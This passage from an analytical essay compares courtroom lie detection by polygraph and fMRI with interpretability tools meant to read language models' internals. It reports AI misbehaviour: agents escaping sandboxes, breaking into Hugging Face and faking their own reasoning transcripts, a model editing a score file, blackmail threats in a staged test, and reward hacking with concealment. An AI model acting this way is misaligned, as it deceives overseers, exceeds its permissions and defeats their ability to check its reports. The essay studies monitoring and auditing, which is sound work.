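| Set to accuse few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

At the low threshold, the agency would have to investigate about 200 people for every spy it found. At the high one, it would miss 8 of the 10 spies. Someone who passes can also gain undeserved trust. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

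Screening would go much worse with the error rates from the mock sabotage experiment. The test would flag all 10 spies, but also two-thirds of their innocent colleagues, or 6,660 people.

Unlike an employee picked at random, a person on trial is already under suspicion because of other evidence. If a suspect has an even chance of lying, failing the same polygraph at its low threshold would raise that probability to 83% by Bayes' rule. A company therefore can't state how reliable a "deceptive" result is without saying who will take the test. The low base rate is a strong objection to screening job applicants or travellers, but it matters much less in a criminal trial. The harder problem there is that nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity for real suspects.

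### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

American courts have two main standards for scientific evidence, and the older one comes from a case about lie detection. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let James Frye, a murder defendant, use the results of a blood-pressure test for lying developed by the psychologist William Marston. The judges required a technique to have gained general acceptance in its scientific field. A judge who applies this standard needs to find out what scientists think of a technique but doesn't need to evaluate the science directly. A new technique that works may therefore be excluded until scientists accept it.

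The Supreme Court replaced this test in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which asks judges to examine the method themselves. They consider, among other things, whether:

- anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- the work has gone through peer review and publication
- the technique has a known or potential error rate, and standards control how people use it
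- scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges can weigh these factors flexibly, and general acceptance has become one consideration among several. Some states kept the *Frye* test.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the wider requirements for expert testimony. In 2012, it required testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that the expert had applied reliably to the case. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. A proposed rule on machine-generated evidence, discussed in a later section, borrows from Rule 702. Under Rule 403, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

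### United States v. Semrau

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care to nursing home patients in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of fraudulently billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his doctors had recorded. Semrau argued that the billing codes were confusing and that he had tried to follow them in good faith. The case therefore depended partly on his intent, and his lawyer asked Cephos for help. Laken agreed to test him and to testify, both at Cephos's expense.

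Laken and the lawyer wrote questions about the charges, such as whether Semrau had used a certain code to cheat Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Laken mixed them with neutral questions, such as whether it was Tuesday, as a baseline. In the scanner, Semrau saw an instruction to lie or tell the truth for each question about the charges.

Semrau had two scans on 30 December 2009. Laken concluded from the first, about the expensive codes, that Semrau was "not deceptive". He concluded from the second, about separate charges of billing for tests of involuntary movements, that Semrau was "being deceptive". Semrau said that he had been very tired. Laken shortened the questions, scanned him again on that topic two weeks later, and concluded that he was not deceptive.

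At a hearing before Magistrate Judge Tu Pham, Laken had to explain why the third scan was more trustworthy than the second. He said that fatigue could affect the result and that the method had "a huge false positive problem". In one 2009 study, the method had correctly identified only 6% of truthful people. This was a reason to doubt the unfavourable scan, but it also weakened Semrau's case, because passing would be evidence of honesty only if fewer than 6% of liars passed.

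Laken's report also treated 6% as the chance that a "deceptive" result was correct, when it was actually the share of truthful people who had passed. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified at the hearing, called that inference mathematically and scientifically incorrect.

Pham recommended excluding the scans and the trial judge agreed, so the jury never heard about them. It convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud, all involving the expensive codes, and acquitted him of every charge about the involuntary-movement tests. These verdicts were the reverse of Laken's conclusions from the first two scans, but they don't prove the scans wrong, because a jury can be mistaken. Semrau was sentenced to 18 months in prison and appealed.

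In September 2012, a three-judge federal appeals panel unanimously upheld the exclusion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Judge Jane Stranch (2012), writing for the panel, found that some of the *Daubert* factors favoured Semrau and the rest went against him. In his favour, researchers could test the theory behind the scans, had done so in laboratories and had published the results.

The main problem was the error rate. Laken had reported laboratory accuracy of 86 to 97%, but conceded under cross-examination that it had unexpectedly fallen to 71% in the mock sabotage study. He knew of no research on people accused of real crimes. Stranch doubted that anyone could measure accuracy in such cases, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying. Researchers could perhaps overcome this serious difficulty by testing people whose statements they can later check against records or recordings, though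 the sample would be small and unusual.

Stranch also found that Laken hadn't followed the procedure used in the research. Semrau was 63, and the studies had covered people aged 18 to 50. None appeared to include a repeat scan to settle conflicting results. She called the repeat a "best two out of three re-test" and warned that the false positive problem could justify scanning anyone until they passed. Repeated scans do make it easier for a liar to pass. If each scan has an 80% chance of catching a liar, and the results are independent, the liar has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two scans and a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

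The judges held that Rule 403 was a separate reason to exclude the evidence. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so it couldn't suggest questions or watch the procedure, and Semrau could have kept a bad result to himself. Earlier decisions had also treated lie detection as highly prejudicial when one side used it only to make a witness more believable. The result also applied to Semrau's answers as a group. Laken admitted that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions, and he could not say how many lies Semrau could have told and still got a "not deceptive" result. The jury had to decide on dozens of separate acts, so an overall judgement was of little use to it.

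Laken also acknowledged that a scan can at most show whether someone believes a statement when they make it, but the charges concerned what Semrau had intended when he sent the bills several years earlier. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a guide from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, notes that a person who sincerely misremembers an event may show no sign of deception, so even a perfect lie detector would not establish what happened.

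The ruling left open whether fMRI lie detection could ever work. An appeals court reviews whether the trial judge made a reasonable decision on the evidence available at the time, and Stranch wrote that better technology might one day meet the standard. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision right given what scientists then knew. *More on Semrau* (2012), on a forensic science blog, found the opinion unclear about which error rate applied to what, but welcomed the court's recognition that describing accuracy takes two numbers. A single figure such as "90% accurate" doesn't show a court whether the mistakes are missed lies or false accusations.

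### Wilson, Smith and the end of the business

The first attempt to use such a scan in an American trial had come in 2010, in *Wilson v. Corestaff Services*, a New York employment case. Cynette Wilson wanted to use a Cephos scan to support a witness's testimony. The judge excluded it mainly because assessing a witness's honesty is the jury's job. He added that the scan would also fail the *Frye* test, because even a brief look at the literature showed that scientists did not accept it as reliable. The first reason would apply even to a perfect lie detector, so better accuracy alone might not have got the scan admitted.

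Gary Smith offered a No Lie MRI scan to support his account when Maryland prosecutors were retrying him for murder in 2012. Experts for the two sides disagreed about the technology, which made general acceptance hard to claim. Judge Eric Johnson applied *Frye* and excluded the scan, writing that the technique "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community". *Frye* and *Daubert* are different tests, but the fMRI evidence failed both.

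Cephos was still advertising its service two months before the appeals court ruled against Semrau. On its website, the company called the technology "unbiased and scientifically validated" and mentioned that it had presented fMRI evidence in court. According to Stranch, Laken knew of only one earlier case in which a court had heard such testimony, a South Carolina appeal after conviction, and it was unclear how the court had used it. Both companies seem to have since stopped selling scans. The court rulings probably contributed, because a legal dispute was one of the few reasons a customer might pay thousands of dollars for a scan.

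### Tests of memory in Iowa and India

Brain-based evidence had a somewhat better reception when its supporters claimed it could detect memories instead of lies. Lawrence Farwell's brain fingerprinting uses EEG to look for a P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after someone sees a rare and meaningful item. In principle, a culprit will produce this wave on seeing a detail of the crime that means nothing to an innocent person.

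Terry Harrington had been in prison in Iowa since 1978 for murdering a security guard. Farwell tested him in 2000 and reported that his brain responded to details of his alibi but not to details of the crime. A missing response is weak evidence so long after the event, because a guilty person might have forgotten a detail or never noticed it. An innocent person may also recognise details of the crime from the trial. The lower court let Farwell testify but refused to overturn the conviction. In *Harrington v. State* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court overturned it because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect. The judges said they didn't need to consider the brain test, so the case is poor support for the claim that brain fingerprinting freed Harrington.

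Police in India used a related EEG method called Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature profiling. The suspect listens to statements about the crime while software checks the EEG for signs of "experiential knowledge", meaning a memory of having taken part. In 2008, a judge in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé and cited the test as part of the evidence. Scientists had published little or no peer-reviewed work on the method, so no one had a good estimate of how often it would find experiential knowledge in someone who had only heard the accusations.

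In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled that the state may not force anyone to undergo brain-based tests, polygraphs or questioning under sedative drugs. It held that compulsion would violate the rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. People may still volunteer, with safeguards such as access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate. The results of voluntary tests are still not admissible, but a court can admit something that investigators discover with their help, such as a hidden weapon. Investigators have continued to use the tests on suspects who agree to them.

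The American judges mostly asked whether a defendant's evidence was reliable enough for a jury. The Indian judges were protecting suspects from the state, and their main reasons would apply equally to a test that made no mistakes. Allowing a test only as a source of leads limits the damage from a false result, as long as investigators keep looking elsewhere. But suspects may feel they have to agree to a test, because the police could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

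### Could flawed evidence still help a jury?

Laken told the court that he would "subject myself to this over a jury any day". Jurors are poor judges of lies. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013) reports that people tell a stranger's lies from truths only about 54% of the time, and that police officers, lawyers and magistrates do no better. The figure comes from a meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that covered nearly 24,500 judgements, according to *Deceptively simple*.

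The legal scholar Frederick Schauer drew on this kind of evidence in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010) to argue that excluding flawed science leaves jurors to rely on something that may be worse, such as whether a witness looked nervous. A scientist who has no good method for answering a question can leave it open, but a court has to reach a verdict. Schauer also argued that the standard for evidence should depend on its use, since evidence too weak to send someone to prison might still be enough to raise a reasonable doubt about their guilt.

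Schauer is right that courts shouldn't simply adopt a laboratory's standard of certainty, but the comparison with jurors is less favourable to fMRI than it looks. When an observer who is right 54% of the time about both lies and truths calls a statement a lie, that judgment has a Bayes factor of about 1.2 (0.54 ÷ 0.46). A "deceptive" scan result has a factor of about 3.7 on the 2005 figures from students and playing cards, but only 1.5 on the figures from the mock sabotage experiment, which was closer to a real accusation. Jurors also have documents, other witnesses and cross-examination to go on, which the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies mostly did not. A scan would add to this evidence rather than replace it, and jurors might give the scan far more weight than a factor of 1.5 justifies.

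The case for admitting scans is weaker still if the defence can choose which ones to present. If defendants disclose only the scans they pass, a jury will see the same result from an honest defendant who passed at once and a dishonest one who passed on the third attempt. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring both sides to agree on the questions and disclose every result. Some American states already admit polygraph results only if both sides agreed to the test beforehand. Such a rule would have answered the objection that Semrau risked nothing by taking the test, but the jury would still have had no reliable estimate of how often the scan was wrong about people in his position.

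## What do companies say they can read in their models?

Cephos made its money from brain scans. Anthropic makes some of the most ambitious claims about reading language models, but it earns its money from the models themselves and gives away much of its interpretability research. It also uses this research to audit its models before releasing them, so it benefits if customers and governments trust the findings. Startups such as Goodfire are closer to the brain-scan companies because they sell interpretability tools. Outside evaluators, who test other companies' models, need a reputation for independence but also need developers to give them access.

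### Why developers want to look inside

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The simplest way to check such a model for bad intentions is to read that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in this kind of monitoring, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) cautioned that the written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

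Interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks and more interested in immediate uses. Google DeepMind's team was the first to change course, retreating from sparse autoencoders during 2025 after publishing negative results for them on practical tasks. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team would choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure its progress with experiments.

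Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" (Lindsey's quotation marks) when it did so.

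These are good reasons to want a tool that works, but they aren't evidence that the current tools do. Neuromarketing firms also benefited from doubts about what people say. Surveys did have faults, but that didn't make engagement scores valid. Lindsey also mentions a growing need to explain the causes of misbehaviour in a way the public can follow. That seems reasonable, though it gives researchers a motive to prefer a method that produces a readable story.

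### Goodfire and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own written reasoning. The agents had researched how to edit or delete those transcripts, and METR found that they had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

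Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He had noticed the same gap in OpenAI's own 51-page report. This doesn't prove that nobody looked inside the model, but METR couldn't even query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry partly blames interpretability tools, and quotes the Google DeepMind team's admission that most of these tools "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks that large models carry out in complicated settings.

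The incident seems to have been good for Goodfire's business anyway. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with the startup while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the breaches. Goodfire already had money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. Cammarata had argued in a long blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers thought. The post drew both praise and scepticism from other researchers.

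Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it expected to be more valuable on its own (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A price of more than $5 billion is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted the technology and the people, but, like Nielsen's purchase of NeuroFocus, it is much weaker evidence that the readings are accurate.

The two companies are nevertheless working together. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems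 a fair description. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier that helps to fix a model is badly placed to judge it independently.

Goodfire's main product, Silico, comes in versions for language models, for the life sciences, and for robotics and vision. Some of what the company offers doesn't require settling what a model thinks. In September, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and methods along with its models, described how Goodfire had used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. A client can check a claim like this by changing the examples, retraining the model and seeing if the behaviour goes away. This makes the claim more like a neuromarketing firm's sales forecast, which can be compared with actual sales, than like an engagement score.

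Some users of AI models are developing their own methods. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two analysts from the bank Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with interpretability. Such monitoring would be useful to a bank, which has to manage the risk of models that other companies built.

### Headlines and technical descriptions

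Companies often describe the same result differently to the public and to specialists. In May 2026, Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that uses one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The post's subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), calls the texts plausible interpretations and notes that the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful.

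In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. The post describes the patterns behind these words as showing what Claude thinks but doesn't say. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), writing for other researchers in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens as a way to read out concepts that the model represents. The title of Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) attributes knowledge to models that earn a reward by cheating, while the summary beneath it reports a signal that accompanies the cheating.

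| Subject | Wording for the public | More technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| The text from an NLA | "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" | "plausible interpretations of model internals" |
| Claude's awareness of tests | NLAs "suggested they believed they were being tested" | "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated" |
| Words from the J-lens | "what Claude is thinking but not saying" | "the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers" |
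| Cheating for reward | "Models know when they're reward hacking" | "a clear internal signal in models that accompanies reward hacking" |

In the last row, the title claims that the model has a belief about its own conduct, but the summary claims only that an observer can decode something. In the second row, the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim, stating that Claude believed it, while the public post hedges with "suggested". So researchers, like publicists, can exaggerate by slipping into the language of belief, perhaps because it is much shorter than an accurate description of the measurement.

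Anthropic's July post describes an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. In the post's boldest wording, Anthropic writes that the J-lens "reveals its intentions", because the words it showed included "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Anthropic is more cautious in the next clause, saying that "realistic" likely indicates the model wanted the numbers to look plausible.

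Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic warns that a match between a reading and an answer is by itself "just a correlation", and swaps one pattern for another to see whether the answer changes. It describes no such test for "manipulation" or "realistic", so it used its strongest language about one of the less thoroughly tested examples. The word "manipulation" may mean the model planned to deceive, or only that it represented what kind of edit it was making.

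### Limits that the companies state

Anthropic is open about many of its tools' weaknesses. In the May post, it acknowledges the most important one, that the explanations can be wrong, and gives an example in which the text mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the conversation, but has no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm a finding by other methods before fully trusting it. The post's subtitle fits badly with Anthropic's early admission that it can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate, because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes.

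The most prominent warning in the July post is about consciousness. Anthropic states near the beginning that its experiments don't show whether Claude feels anything, and returns to the subject at length. It warns near the end that the J-lens is an imperfect method that can only find concepts corresponding to single tokens. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey gave specialists a fuller account, explaining that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the lens and describing an improved version that filters out spurious words. Readers of the page were asked to treat such results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

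The warning about consciousness reached the press. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* says near the top that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude experiences anything, and notes that the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. It then quotes a line from Anthropic's video, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us." Newspaper readers may care most about whether Claude is conscious, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often the words on the list are wrong, which the warning doesn't cover.

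### Who can check the claims?

Anthropic has been far more open than the neuromarketing vendors who kept their formulas secret. It released the code for both methods, NLAs already trained for several open models, and online demonstrations. It also invited neuroscientists, philosophers and a competitor to comment on the J-lens work. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic chose the commentators, so they weren't a random sample of critics, but a rival's replication is much better evidence than a vendor's assurance that its clients were satisfied.

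Outsiders can run the released code on open models but not on Claude, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. They can therefore find general faults in the J-lens, but they can't repeat the readings Anthropic took of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model.

Anthropic publishes some results that make its models look bad. Besides the faked scores, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to threaten blackmail in some runs of a staged test after researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognising the test. This counts against the suspicion that the company uses the tools only to make its products look good. But an alarming discovery is also good publicity for the tool that made it, and Anthropic has the most to gain commercially from its models when an audit finds nothing serious.

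There is also a technical reason to be more suspicious of a result that shows no problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". Laken's "not deceptive" scans had the same weakness in court. Nanda also doubts that interpretability, or any other current line of research, will provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people.

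Developers could address the problem of private weights by letting outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. The agreements OpenAI signed in November are more limited. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, so it had political as well as scientific reasons to sign.

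Two of the evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, also have products. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appears on a website that promotes a tool called Watcher. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appears on a website that offers Docent, which analyses how AI agents behave. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and to judge whether reasoning about doing so would be detectable. Both groups gain experience and standing from the work, and would presumably like OpenAI to invite them back.

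The terms give Apollo some protection against pressure to keep quiet. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public.

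Apollo has already used its freedom to discuss the conditions. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo won't be able to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

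## How well do tools that turn activations into words work?

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce scores and features, which someone still has to interpret. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), activation oracles and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) produce words instead. Words are much easier to use, but a single sentence can contain several claims about a model, any of which could be wrong.

### How an NLA works

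An NLA is a pair of language models made from copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together in repeated rounds:

1. They run ordinary text through the target model and record the activation *h* at one layer and position, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
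2. They insert *h* into the verbaliser's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description of four or five short snippets. It never sees the original text.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
4. The closer *ĥ* is to *h*, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

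The error, or reconstruction loss, is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The team convert it into a score:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

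Unmodified copies of the target model write nonsense when first given an activation, so the training needs a warm start. The team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each of many text snippets. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The team acknowledges that the prompt to Opus is leading and builds in unknown biases. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of the summaries. NLA text reads like a report of thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned from another model's guesses about thoughts.

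The design resembles the decoder that Tang and colleagues used on brain scans, which also proposed words and checked how well those words predicted the recorded activity. Tang's team could compare the decoder's output with the story the person had heard, but nobody has a record of how a model interpreted a text.

### False sentences that help the reconstructor

Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA produced a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of annals. The claim probably still helped the reconstructor, because the activation for a passage about Korean records is likely to be close to the activation for a passage about those annals.

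The main objection in Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it describes the activation truthfully. A finding by Zhang and Turner, reported by Lek, Xia and colleagues in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), supports this objection. NLAs trained from different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their explanations differed in plausibility. If less plausible explanations do about as well, the reconstruction score can't be a good measure of whether their claims are true.

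False claims are also common. Lek and colleagues had a language model split NLA descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description from the Qwen NLA correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

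A language model that saw only one of these descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be useful even if many of its individual claims are wrong. The 76% to 93% also isn't the rate at which NLAs are wrong about the model, because a claim about what the model expects to come next could be correct without any support in the text so far.

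More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that it rose, along with defects in the writing. They also show mathematically that the training can ignore true information. For activations scaled to length 1, the lowest average loss that any reconstructor can achieve after reading a description *z* is

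2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that fit *z*. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best loss is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser earns nothing for a true and informative statement. Lek's team propose a different reward that does depend on such information. It slowed the growth of false claims, although it still doesn't reward truth directly.

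Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their snippets hardly reduced the reconstruction score, so the two halves of the NLA probably aren't using a private code. Fraser-Taliente's team also found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about its details, and that claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

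Anthropic's practice of looking for recurring themes in NLA output is therefore sensible for claims about the text, the only claims the team could test. It may work less well for claims about the model's reasoning, because a bias from the warm start could produce the same false theme at every position. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, instead of relying on the overall score.

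NLAs have had at least one clear success in suggesting hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA text repeatedly referred to the relevant language well before the model switched, in one case before the user had mentioned vodka. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can check this explanation without relying on the NLA.

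The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA text at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text made Opus more likely to give an odd number.

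These edits show that the text can point to something that affects the output. Fraser-Taliente's team take the second edit as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may be responding to the edit as it would to a new instruction. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### How often does Claude suspect a test?

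Anthropic's most widely quoted NLA result concerns evaluation awareness. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente's team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, produced an NLA description at each, and had a language model judge whether the description indicated awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97%. This suggests that the judge interpreted the descriptions correctly, but it can't show that they accurately describe the model's activations.

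By this measure, Anthropic found awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Claude never mentioned any suspicion in the destructive-action tests. The rate was under 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

Since nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes it is in a test, the team changed things that ought to affect the belief:

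- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never voiced any awareness.
- They added a direction to the activations that came from comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar control prompt. Pushing towards "test" raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing away lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise.

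All three results fit the claim that Claude suspects a test, but Šekrst and Geld point out that they fit other claims equally well, because a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. Devbunova's first probe had the same problem. One of the SWE-bench descriptions that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format". Claude may recognise a familiar type of problem without concluding anything about whether it is being tested. The second manipulation is weak evidence for another reason. If researchers insert a pattern associated with tests, a working verbaliser should mention tests whether or not the model believes it is in one.

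The rule that one description in 50 is enough also makes false alarms more likely. If each description has a chance *p* of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, then

chance of wrongly flagging a transcript = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

| Error rate per token | Transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% |

An error rate of 1% per token would produce more flags than the team found on SWE-bench. Small chances of error add up over many tokens, as they did in the dead salmon scan, where thousands of voxels each had a small chance of passing the test. An auditor who read 500 tokens instead of 50 would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts even at an error rate of 0.1%.

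The controls suggest the real error rate is much lower than 1%. Under 1% of claude.ai conversations triggered a flag, which implies at most about 0.02% per token if the formula holds. Errors would have to be 30 times as common on SWE-bench to account for all 26%. That is conceivable because coding differs from ordinary conversation, so Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a better control. The team flagged 2 of 50 internal Claude Code transcripts (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags look more like confusion between discussing a test and taking one than random noise. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be well above 4%, but probably not as high as 26%.

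The formula also assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, which is doubtful. Errors may cluster in transcripts on misleading topics, in which case fewer transcripts would have a false flag than the formula predicts. I think the 26% reflects a real difference in what Opus 4.6 represents on SWE-bench, but not necessarily a belief that it is being tested. It also doesn't measure how strongly Claude suspects anything. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens examined often missed the relevant passage in a response thousands of tokens long.

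### Finding a motive that someone planted

Researchers can score a tool properly when they know the answer in advance. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because its training data included fabricated research papers in which reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

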